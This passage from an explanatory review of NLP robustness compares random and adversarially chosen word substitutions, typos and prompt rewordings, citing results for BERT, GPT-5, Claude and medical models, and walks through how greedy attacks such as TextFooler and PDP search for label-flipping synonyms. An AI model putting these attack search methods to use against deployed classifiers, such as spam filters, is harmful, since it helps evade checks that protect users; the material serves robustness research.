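| MR | BiLSTM | 55.00% | 69.70% | 72.27% | 81.82% |
| MR | BERT | 33.79% | 48.35% | 60.67% | 73.63% |
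| IMDB | BiLSTM | 85.4% | 86.24% | 94.7% | 99.45% |
| IMDB | BERT | 71.4% | 82.63% | 87.1% | 92.51% |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 59.2% | 72.05% | 50.5% | 50.93% |
| SNLI | BERT | 63.6% | 69.94% | 58.7% | 71.10% |

The first paper, by Yang and colleagues on quantifying robustness, and the second use the same kinds of models, method of building synonym lists and 25% limit. But all twelve attack success rates are higher in the second paper, by up to 14.7 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce differences that large and consistent, even with only 200 texts, and neither paper explains them. The broad contrast with PR still holds, since the higher rates make the models look more vulnerable to attack. But the size of the gap for a given model is uncertain by at least several points.

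### Random baselines in attack papers

Researchers who propose an attack usually compare it with other attacks. Few papers include a baseline of random word substitutions, which would show how much of the attack's success comes from its search. When papers do include one, the comparison depends on how the random substitutions are made.

The number of tries matters because repeated random draws amount to a crude attack, in which the attacker can stop at the first success. If PR is 0.99, one random variant fools the model 1% of the time, but at least one of 100 variants does so 63% of the time. At a PR of 0.999, the chance for 100 variants falls to about 10%. A baseline that allows many tries can therefore have a high success rate against a model that almost always survives a single random change.

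*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced genetic search for word substitution, compares its full attack with a baseline called Perturb. Perturb picks the word to replace at random, but then tries up to four synonyms and keeps the one that most increases the model's score for the wrong label, so the comparison is between two attacks. On 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, the full attack fooled an LSTM 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average, while Perturb succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. On SNLI, the full attack succeeded on 70% of the texts, while Perturb never succeeded within the allowed number of changes.

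Repeatedly choosing the best of a few synonyms at random positions still fooled the LSTM on 52% of the reviews. An attacker who chooses synonyms well therefore doesn't need to know which words matter most.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, use a truly random baseline, but for a different kind of failure. They change a few words of a test sentence to make a new sentence that sounds natural but may have a different meaning. They then test whether replacing one word of the new sentence with a synonym changes the model's label. In one sentence about a film, they changed the ending of "resembles a bad high school production of grease" to "of musicals". Replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" then changed the label from negative to positive.

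A guided search that could change up to six words found such a sentence for 96.0% to 99.8% of test examples. Changing up to six words at random found one for only 15.2% to 25.1%, in models that Zhang and colleagues had trained specifically to resist synonym substitution. Both methods drew on the same kind of neighbouring sentences, so most of the difference comes from the search. Random changes still led to a failure near roughly one sentence in five, which is not negligible given that training. The random rates can't be converted into a PR, because the new sentences don't have to keep the original's meaning.

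The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) starts with random substitution because the attacker sees only the model's label and has no scores to guide the search. The program picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the label changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the model's label wrong. Because the program checks the label after each substitution, it has dozens of chances to cause an error on a long text, which makes this step much more effective than a single random draw.

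Jia and colleagues provide indirect evidence from training. They trained networks on the original texts plus four random variants of each, drawn uniformly from all the allowed substitutions. Under a genetic attack, a convolutional network trained this way on IMDB classified 35.2% of test reviews correctly. A network with ordinary training classified 7.9% correctly, though its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89%. Training on random substitutions therefore helped, but the network still misclassified most reviews under attack.

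IMDB reviews had a median of $10^{31}$ possible variants in this experiment, so training on four random variants per review covered almost none of them. The same training worked much better on SNLI, which has far fewer variants, and raised one network's accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 70.8%. Using up to 64 random variants per review on IMDB didn't produce high accuracy under attack either, which suggests that the combinations of substitutions that cause errors are too rare to turn up in a random sample of any practical size.

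### Comparisons beyond text classification

In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) used one paraphrasing program to make both crafted and non-crafted changes to paragraphs in which models had to find the answer to a question. Ordinary paraphrases caused no large increase in errors. The researchers then found the five words whose removal most damaged a model's answer and made the program avoid those words. On 1,000 questions, this lowered the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 89.96 to 84.55. Targeting made the paraphrases more harmful, but the five-point drop is small compared with the effects of word-level attacks on classifiers.

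The most closely matched comparison of crafted and random changes is in *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026). It tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters, on 300 Wikipedia passages. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. The crafted version used a method called HotFlip. The program chose a fixed share of positions at random. At each one, it used the model's gradients to shortlist the 50 tokens that seemed likely to do the most harm, tried them all and kept the most harmful. The random version replaced the token at each of the same positions with one drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

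The positions are identical, so any difference must come from the choice of token. Chan and colleagues measured the damage by the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. A higher loss means worse predictions.

| Model | Crafted, 5% of tokens | Random, 5% of tokens | Crafted, 30% of tokens | Random, 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
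| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

Crafted tokens did more damage in every case, but random tokens also did a lot. GPT-2 has a loss of 3.92 on the unaltered passages, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 50. Random replacements at 5% lowered this to about 1 in 123, and crafted ones lowered it to about 1 in 217. Random tokens therefore increased the loss about 60% as much as crafted ones did. This gap is much smaller than the one between PDP and random synonyms for BERT.

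One reason is that a random token changes a text much more than a synonym does and usually doesn't preserve its meaning, so it doesn't count as a perturbation in the sense used for weak robustness. When Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, GPT-2's loss rose only to 4.21. They did not test a crafted attack restricted to synonyms.

The measure itself is another reason. Loss responds to every shift in the model's probabilities, including shifts too small to change a classifier's label and so its PR. The average loss also includes the inserted tokens themselves. If a token is drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, its expected loss is at least $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Replacing 5% of the tokens must then add roughly

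$$0.05 \times (10.8 - 3.9) \approx 0.35$$

to the average, even if the model predicts the rest of the passage as well as before. That is about 40% of the increase that random tokens caused.

Chan and colleagues also had the models continue both the original and altered passages, and measured the difference between the continuations on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-2, with 5% of tokens changed, the difference was 0.25 for crafted changes and 0.18 for random ones. With 30% changed, it was 0.64 and 0.57. The crafted changes again had a larger effect, but not by a wide margin. A model that writes text can respond differently in many more ways than one that chooses between two labels.

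### Newer classifiers

Word-level attacks still work on pre-trained classifiers. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) combined genetic search with word embeddings to find replacements that fit the context. In their best case, the attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while the earlier BAE attack cut it to 27.6%. The new attack changed almost twice as many words as BAE, and its altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Singh and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks, so the result adds to the evidence on crafted perturbations but not random ones.

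*Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) reports results for ChatGPT, a far bigger model than BERT, used as a classifier. After synonym substitution, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 57.8% on Amazon reviews and from 80.7% to 38.7% on the shorter texts of SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. These large losses would count against weak robustness if the synonyms had been random, but the paper treats the substitutions as an attack and gives no separate figures for random ones.

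None of these studies tests a large language model as a classifier under both an attack and random substitutions from the same synonym lists. The direct evidence for a wide gap between the two therefore comes only from BERT and the BiLSTM, on three datasets of short texts and film reviews.

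## Typos, paraphrases and other real-world changes

Whether most perturbations are harmless depends on the kind of perturbation. Most of the models tested handle paraphrases about as well as random synonyms, but they handle typos and stray spaces less well. When the task is to write computer code, broken words in the request can ruin almost every answer.

### Early evidence of damage

Doubts that models can handle real-world noise predate the idea of weak robustness. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English. They inserted mistakes that people had made into the talks, taken from Wikipedia's edit history and from texts by language learners. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One system's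 score for French fell from 42.54 to 17.42. Google Translate's score fell from 43.3 to 16.7, and running a spell checker first raised it only to 21.4.

However, the texts behind the headline scores had far more errors than most people would make. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, about 40% of the words in the French and German test talks and half in the Czech ones. They report substantial drops with less noise too. Translation is also a harder test than classification, because every misspelled word can spoil part of the output, while a classifier can often predict the correct label from the remaining words.

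Training on artificial typos only partly protects a model against natural errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that it recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors.

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, made far fewer changes to each text, from one to four. They tested four models on five tasks. The scores below are for the large version of BERT, with at most one change per text.

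| Change | Classifying questions | Judging sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Extra letter in a word | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Two letters swapped | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| Word repeated | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| Singular verb made plural, or the reverse | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Verb tense changed | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Synonym | 65.7 | 67.5 |

BERT lost 13 to 15 points from an extra letter, but at most 5 from a repeated word or a wrong verb form. The loss of about 25 points from synonyms is hard to reconcile with the high PR that Huang and colleagues found, though the synonym lists may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues kept only the five closest synonyms of each word, whereas Moradi and Samwald used WordNet, and one of their examples replaces "diameter" with "diam" and "golf" with "golf_game". They removed or relabeled texts whose meaning had changed, but evidently kept some with awkward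 wordings like these.

Additional typos did little further harm. In the sentiment task, BERT's average loss from character-level changes was 17.4 points with one change per text and 21.3 with up to four. If each change independently had a 19% chance of turning a correct answer into a wrong one, four changes would turn 57% of correct answers wrong, a loss of about 52 points. The much smaller actual loss suggests that BERT misclassifies a minority of texts after almost any typo but still classifies most texts correctly after several.

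People and models find different changes difficult. Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the characters in a paragraph with look-alikes from other alphabets, and human readers couldn't tell the result from the original. Yet models made more errors on this kind of change than on random word replacements, which kept the meaning in only 65% of cases. They made the fewest errors on ordinary paraphrases, which kept the meaning in 83% of cases.

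### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, posted in March 2026 and revised in October) is the widest test on newer models. It covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models, three from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama 3.1 and 3.3. Six of its eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA). The other two are HumanEval, which asks for computer code, and GSM8K, which asks for solutions to mathematics problems.

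Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of change to prompts, in four groups. Word-level changes altered spelling and spacing or dropped common words such as "of". Padding added five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks to each end of the prompt. Augmentation added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the paraphrasing group, GPT-4o reworded the question by changing its words, by changing its syntax, or with no restriction on the kind of change.

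The table shows how much each change lowered the accuracy of four of the models, in percentage points averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts included no worked examples. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy without changes* | *78.64* | *73.97* | *81.53* | *43.48* |
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.32 |
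| Common words dropped | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.15 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 9.42 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 2.45 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 6.28 |
| Padding: quotation marks | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 21.61 |
| Padding: spaces | −1.46 | −0.83 | 5.41 | 3.56 |
| Padding: line breaks | −1.00 | 0.11 | 1.97 | 3.29 |
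| Persona | 0.96 | 4.01 | 0.35 | 14.78 |
| Emotional phrase | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.83 | 2.53 |
| Explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.32 | −1.81 |
| Paraphrase: new words | 0.08 | 4.83 | 0.45 | −2.73 |
| Paraphrase: new syntax | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | −1.78 |
| Paraphrase: free | −0.07 | 4.55 | 0.23 | −3.23 |

Romanou and colleagues' main results give only the most harmful change in each group. The largest loss from a word-level change is 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5, and the largest from a paraphrase is 0.38 and 5.66. The average loss across the six word-level changes is much lower, at 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Across all 15 changes, the averages are 1.5 and 4.1. Even these averages don't describe ordinary use, because the 15 kinds of change don't occur equally often in real prompts.

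The changes were also heavy. By default, each word had a 50% chance of a typo, and the program that added spaces inserted up to ten after about one character in ten. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the open-weight models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number rose, so one typo in a question should do much less harm than the table suggests. But some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone.

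With only six benchmarks, the averages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the worst word-level change runs from about 4 to 10 points for Claude and from about 4 to 17 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not hold at its usual settings. The small losses from paraphrases may have little to do with robustness. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions in more standard language that is easier for other models, though GPT-5 still lost about five points on the paraphrases.

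Some of the losses in the table may come from answers in the wrong format rather than from misunderstood questions. Typos, dropped words and extra spaces lowered Claude's score by 4.28 to 6.49 points in the table. In a separate test, the same three changes lowered it by an average of 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.38 with it, but that test left out every question for which the program couldn't extract an answer from Claude's output. The two tests may also weight the benchmarks differently.

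#### Whether the questions kept their meaning

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 pairs of questions for the four riskiest word-level changes and found five that did not meet this standard. Three human experts labeled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of it. The failures included a broken "greater than" and a missing "of" in a statement about quantities.

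The criterion is lenient, since a reader may need much more effort to answer a badly misspelled question. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM Research software library with 68 kinds of text change and uses a stricter test, in which a Llama model judged whether each altered text meant the same as the original. The model judged the meaning unchanged for every formatting and padding change, but for only 74% of word-level changes. The two studies' rates don't contradict each other, because the texts and methods differ, but the assumption of unchanged meaning is clearly weakest for word-level noise.

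#### Rankings and open-ended tasks

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each case is a ranking of all six on one benchmark, so one swap anywhere in the list is enough, although Tran describes the result as a reversal between two models. Several of the models have similar scores, and a loss of a few points can easily reorder them. The three Qwen models, for example, have average accuracies of 81.53%, 78.50% and 75.71%. Some changes reordered the models more than others. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for line breaks at each end of the prompt.

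Word-level changes lowered scores far more when models had to write code. Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval fell from 37.20% to 0.92%, and Llama 3.3-70B's fell from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models copied the broken words into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which a computer cannot run even if the reasoning behind them is right. On the mathematics problems, the same changes lowered Qwen's score by 14.88 points but Llama's by only 3.22.

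### Small losses and many changed answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once in their original form and once with typos. If 6 answers turn from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 3 points, but 9 answers have changed. The flip rate, the share of answers that change, is 9%. In general, if $b$ answers turn wrong, $c$ turn right and $d$ change from one wrong answer to another, then out of $n$ questions

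$$\text{net loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c+d}{n}$$

The net loss is therefore only a lower limit on the flip rate. Tran reports an extreme case in which replacing words with ones that people often confuse them with barely changed each model's accuracy but changed around fifty of its answers. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports flip rates of about 19.5% for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano under one kind of prompt change, although their accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points.

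The net loss is enough for a company that only wants to know how many questions its system will get right. But for a patient who asks the same question in two ways and gets two different answers, the 3 answers that improve do not cancel out the 6 that get worse.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues try to capture this instability by splitting the variance of a model's results in two. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in version $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that it answers correctly. Then

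$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

The first term is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

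Two models with 80% accuracy have the same total variance, $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, but can differ in brittleness. A model that always misses the same 20 of 100 questions has a brittleness of 0. If a model instead answers each question correctly in 80% of that question's versions, its brittleness is 1.

Romanou and colleagues report a brittleness of roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. For a model with 80% accuracy, a score of one half means that if two versions of a question are chosen at random, there is a 16% chance that the model gets one right and the other wrong. With a score of one quarter, the chance is 8%.

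The share $p_i$ is similar to PR, but it is computed from a short list of different changes instead of all the synonym swaps in a perturbation space. A brittle model can still be weakly robust around most questions by this measure. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly in every version, 10% in none and 50% in four out of five versions. Its accuracy is 80% and its brittleness is one half, but $p_i$ exceeds 2/3 for 90% of the questions.

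Each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its output counts as sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound. A harsher set of changes would also raise the score. They find that wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and suggest this is because modern models have become about equally competent on these tests. Guessing could also increase wording's share of the variance, particularly on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, because a model that is guessing may choose a different answer each time the prompt changes.

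### Medical advice

In medicine, even a flip rate of a few percent can mean that some patients get the wrong advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, needs an in-person visit, and needs a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more emotional or more uncertain. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original case.

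On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the cases were rewritten in a more emotional tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 points. A rewrite might have changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, Llama 3.3-70B lost 3.5, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, lost only 1.3. One of DeepSeek's results for the three decisions is printed as a loss of 0.7, but the average of 14.2 is correct only if that figure should be 10.7.

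The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases. This isn't a fair measure of human stability, because Gourabathina and colleagues chose cases in which the physicians' advice had not changed. But that selection doesn't explain the models' losses, and each model's answer was the majority of three runs, which should remove some of the randomness. The losses are net, so the number of patients whose advice changed could be higher. An earlier comparison, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), also found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or style changed.

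Rewording a prompt can be harmless even when a model is choosing between medical treatments. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on such choices. The researchers also repeated identical prompts to measure how often the answer varied by chance, so that they wouldn't mistake randomness for sensitivity to wording. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the answer no more often than repeating it did. Reversing the patient's stated values changed the answer much more often, as it should.

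Models that answer questions about medical images are less stable. One such model correctly answered 78.7% of questions about chest X-rays but flipped 74% of its predictions when the question was paraphrased, according to *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026). Targeted training reduced that to 13%. *PSF-Med* (2026) compares types of rewording and finds that simple word swaps, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", cause the fewest flips. Changing how a question refers to the presence or absence of a finding causes the most, even when the meaning stays the same. GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8% on the 500 questions that flipped most often across models, so the rates should be lower on typical questions.

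### Which changes are mostly harmless

For most of the language models tested, it is fair to say that most synonym swaps and paraphrases are harmless if they keep the spelling and format intact. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is a partial exception, and the X-ray model is a much larger one. Paraphrases that also change the tone are less safe, at least in medical advice.

Typos and spacing errors do more damage, but most multiple-choice answers survive them. Even with typos in about half the words, GPT-5 kept seven-eighths of its accuracy. None of these studies tested current models on typing errors at the rate people normally make them, which is the case that matters most to ordinary users. On code, models are not weakly robust at the noise levels in Brittlebench.

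Formatting changes vary in their effect. Padding hardly affected the two commercial models, but putting quotation marks around the prompt halved Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy. A model can also be robust to one kind of change and fragile under another. MedGemma was the most stable of the five models in the triage study, but in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) it changed its answer 59.1% of the time when researchers shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions.

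Added context may not count as a perturbation, because it can give the model a reason to answer differently. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. A persona or an emotional phrase gives the model no such reason. Each lowered Claude's score by less than one point, but a persona lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score by almost 15.

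This work did not test errors from scanned documents. Wu and colleagues came closest by using look-alike characters, but they replaced a quarter of all characters, and a scanner is more likely to confuse ordinary letters and digits, such as "l" and "1".

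## How rare failures can be easy to find

An attack succeeds if it finds a single failing text in the perturbation space. The attacker can try many texts and use the model's scores to see which changes bring the label closer to flipping. Attackers can therefore often find failures within a few hundred runs of the classifier, even if failures make up 1% of the space or much less.

### Repeated tries

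The chance that $N$ independent random draws include at least one failure is

$$1 - PR^N$$

At a PR of 0.99, where 1% of the changed texts cause a failure, the chance of finding at least one failure rises from 63% for 100 random draws to 99.3% for 500. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the share of failures, which is 300 here. A customer who words a complaint once has a 1% chance of triggering a failure, but a spammer who can submit 500 versions of a message and needs only one to pass the filter is almost certain to succeed.

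Over a test set, the success rate of repeated draws depends on how the failures are spread across texts. Suppose the average PR is 0.99. If every text has that score, 500 draws per text fool the model on 99% of texts. If half the texts have a PR of 0.98 and the other half have no failures, the average is the same, but draws can fool the model on at most half the texts, however many are made.

Published attacks run the classifier so many times that random guessing alone would sometimes find a failure. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler ran BERT an average of 166 times per MR sentence and 1,134 times per IMDB review. An attacker who tried 1,134 random variants of a text would find a failure 68% of the time if one variant in a thousand failed, and 11% of the time if one in ten thousand did.

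However, nearly all texts drawn at random from the whole space are heavily altered. Drawing many texts can therefore explain why failures turn up, but not why attacks find them so close to the original.

### A greedy attack

TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by importance. It deletes one word at a time, runs the model on what remains, and records how far the score for the correct label falls. If $F_y(X)$ is the model's score for the correct label $y$, and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

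$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus i})$$

When deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance. It then sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the".

Next, the program takes the most important word and looks up to 50 close synonyms. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the meaning of the sentence too much, as measured by a separate network that compares sentences. It then runs the model on the text with each remaining synonym substituted in turn. If any of them changes the label, the program returns the altered text whose meaning is closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

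The review "A dull film with a weak plot and a silly ending" had 27 variants, and the model failed only on the one with "tedious", "thin" and "daft". Suppose that the model gives the original a score of 0.90 for negative, and that deleting words shows "dull" to be the most important, followed by "weak" and "silly". The attack could then go as follows:

| Word | Scores with each synonym | Choice |
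|---|---|---|
| dull | boring 0.88, tedious 0.79 | tedious |
| weak | feeble 0.77, thin 0.62 | thin |
| silly | foolish 0.58, daft 0.45 | daft (label changes) |

The attack takes 18 runs of the model: one for the original, eleven for the deletions and six for the synonyms. Checking all 27 variants would hardly take longer. But if the text had 20 replaceable words with two synonyms each, there would be almost 3.5 billion variants, while the attack would need at most 40 runs for the synonyms and about one more for each word in the text. Each additional word with two synonyms triples the number of variants but adds at most three runs to the attack.

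The attack's success depends heavily on the ranking. Jin and colleagues replaced it with randomly chosen positions, but altered the same share of words and still picked the most harmful synonym at each position. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 87% to 21% on MR, from 87% to 14% on news articles, and from 96% to 34% on SNLI. Alzantot and colleagues had more success with random positions on IMDB, but its long reviews give the attacker many more positions to use.

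The search also depends on one particular model's answers. When Jin and colleagues gave a small convolutional network the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, it mislabeled 16% of them, compared with about 11% of unaltered reviews. For that network, a text crafted against BERT is therefore close to one changed without any intent to fool a model. The attacks transferred better on SNLI, where a different network mislabeled 42% of the texts crafted against BERT, compared with about 16% of unaltered texts.

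### Keeping several candidates

A greedy attack commits to one substitution at a time, so it can miss substitutions that work only in combination. PDP, the attack by Yang and colleagues, reduces this risk by working on several altered texts at once.

If a program tried all five synonyms and the original word at one position, then did the same at a second position for each resulting text, and so on, it would eventually find the best adversarial example. But the number of texts would grow sixfold at each position. PDP therefore keeps only the $K$ texts with the lowest scores for the correct label. Each round has three steps:

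1. Discard all but the $K$ most promising texts.
2. Look ahead at every position not yet used. Take some of the remaining texts, try every synonym at that position, and record the lowest score for the correct label. Choose the position where this score is lowest.
3. Put every allowed word at the chosen position in each of the $K$ texts, which gives up to $6K$ new ones. Stop if one of them fools the model within the limit on substitutions.

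The original word is always among the allowed words, so a text can pass through a round unchanged. Because the program looks ahead again in every round, it can account for earlier substitutions, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once, by deletion. In the worst case, the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length.

The extra effort helps mainly on long texts. Against BERT on IMDB, PDP's successful attacks changed an average of 2.87% of the words, compared with 8.47% for TextFooler's. PDP used the fewest substitutions of the three attacks on 498 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, but on only 30 of the 956 MR sentences. Neither TextFooler nor SemPSO ever used fewer than PDP.

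PDP can still discard a text that would have led to a better result. Finding the adversarial example with the fewest substitutions is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A network might have a single failing combination of five synonyms among 51.6 million variants and give high scores to all the others. A greedy search would then do no better than random draws, because the scores would not guide it toward the failure. The success of TextFooler and PDP suggests that trained classifiers rarely behave like this, and that their scores usually fall step by step before a failure.

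### A model with additive effects

A simple model, which nobody has fitted to real data, shows how large the gap between random and chosen substitutions can become. It uses the sentence with 20 replaceable words, five synonyms for each and a limit of five substitutions. It assumes a margin of 4, measured on the network's raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two labels, this margin gives the correct one a probability of about 98%.

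We assume that each of the 100 possible substitutions shifts the margin by its own fixed amount and that these amounts add up. We draw the amounts independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, so on average a substitution favours neither label.

The standard deviation of a sum of $k$ independent shifts is $0.8\sqrt{k}$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the chance that $k$ random substitutions change the label is

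$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4}{0.8\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

For five substitutions, the standard deviation is 1.79, so an error needs a shift of 2.24 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 1.3% of the time.

An attacker would instead make the most harmful synonym substitution first, then the next most harmful at another position, and so on. The most harmful of 100 such shifts lowers the margin by about 2.0 on average.

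| Words substituted | Typical random shift | Chance that random words flip the label | Average drop from the best-chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.00003% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.02% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.19% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.62% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3% | 8.0 |

Three well-chosen words are usually enough to use up the margin of 4. Their shifts all push in the same direction, so the total grows almost in proportion to the number of words. The growth is slightly slower than proportional because the attacker uses the best positions first. Random shifts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of words.

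Over a wide range of margins, a text can therefore have a high PR and still be easy to attack. In this model, PR exceeds 0.9 once the margin is above about 2.3, but five chosen words can overcome margins of up to about 8. The attack would succeed on most texts with margins between those values, and those texts would also count as robust under random substitutions. A classifier with nearly all its margins in that range would have a high attack success rate and a high PR around almost every text.

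The model's result is also plausible when the attacker picks positions at random but uses the best synonym at each. Changing three words then changes the label about 10% of the time, and changing four does so about 40% of the time. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, choosing positions at random succeeded 21% of the time on MR, where the attack changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a sentence of 20. The agreement is partly luck, since BERT's margins vary and the synonym lists were different.

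#### What guidance saves

At a margin of 4, random search is about as quick as guided search. About 1.2% of the 51.6 million variants fail, so random draws need 80 tries on average. A guided search that measures each of the 100 single substitutions needs 101 runs, including one on the original text.

The two methods differ at larger margins. Random search needs about 2,600 draws at a margin of 6 and about 270,000 at a margin of 8. The program that measures single substitutions still needs 101 runs, because in an additive model those runs determine the margin of every variant. If the effects of words depend on each other, single substitutions predict margins less reliably, and a search such as PDP has to keep measuring throughout.

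#### A long review

The same reasoning works for IMDB. Suppose that all 215 words of an average review are replaceable, with five synonyms each, and that the margin is 13 times the standard deviation of one substitution's effect. The four most harmful word substitutions would lower the margin by about 11.7 standard deviations and the five most harmful by about 14.4, so an attacker would need to change five words, about as many as PDP changed.

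A random variant with 53 substitutions has a typical total shift of $\sqrt{53} \approx 7.3$ standard deviations. Such variants change the label about 4% of the time, which gives a PR of about 0.96, consistent with the finding that PR exceeds 0.9 around most IMDB reviews. With only five substitutions, a random search would need over 300 million draws on average to find a failure.

The result assumes that random substitutions favour neither label on average. If each one pushed this review slightly towards the wrong label, the 53 pushes would add up instead of cancelling, and PR would drop below 0.9 once the average push exceeded about 7% of the standard deviation. Within this model, the high scores on IMDB imply that synonym swaps are close to neutral on average for most reviews. Random changes to prompts may not be, since Zhou and colleagues found consistent drift.

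### The geometry of a flat boundary

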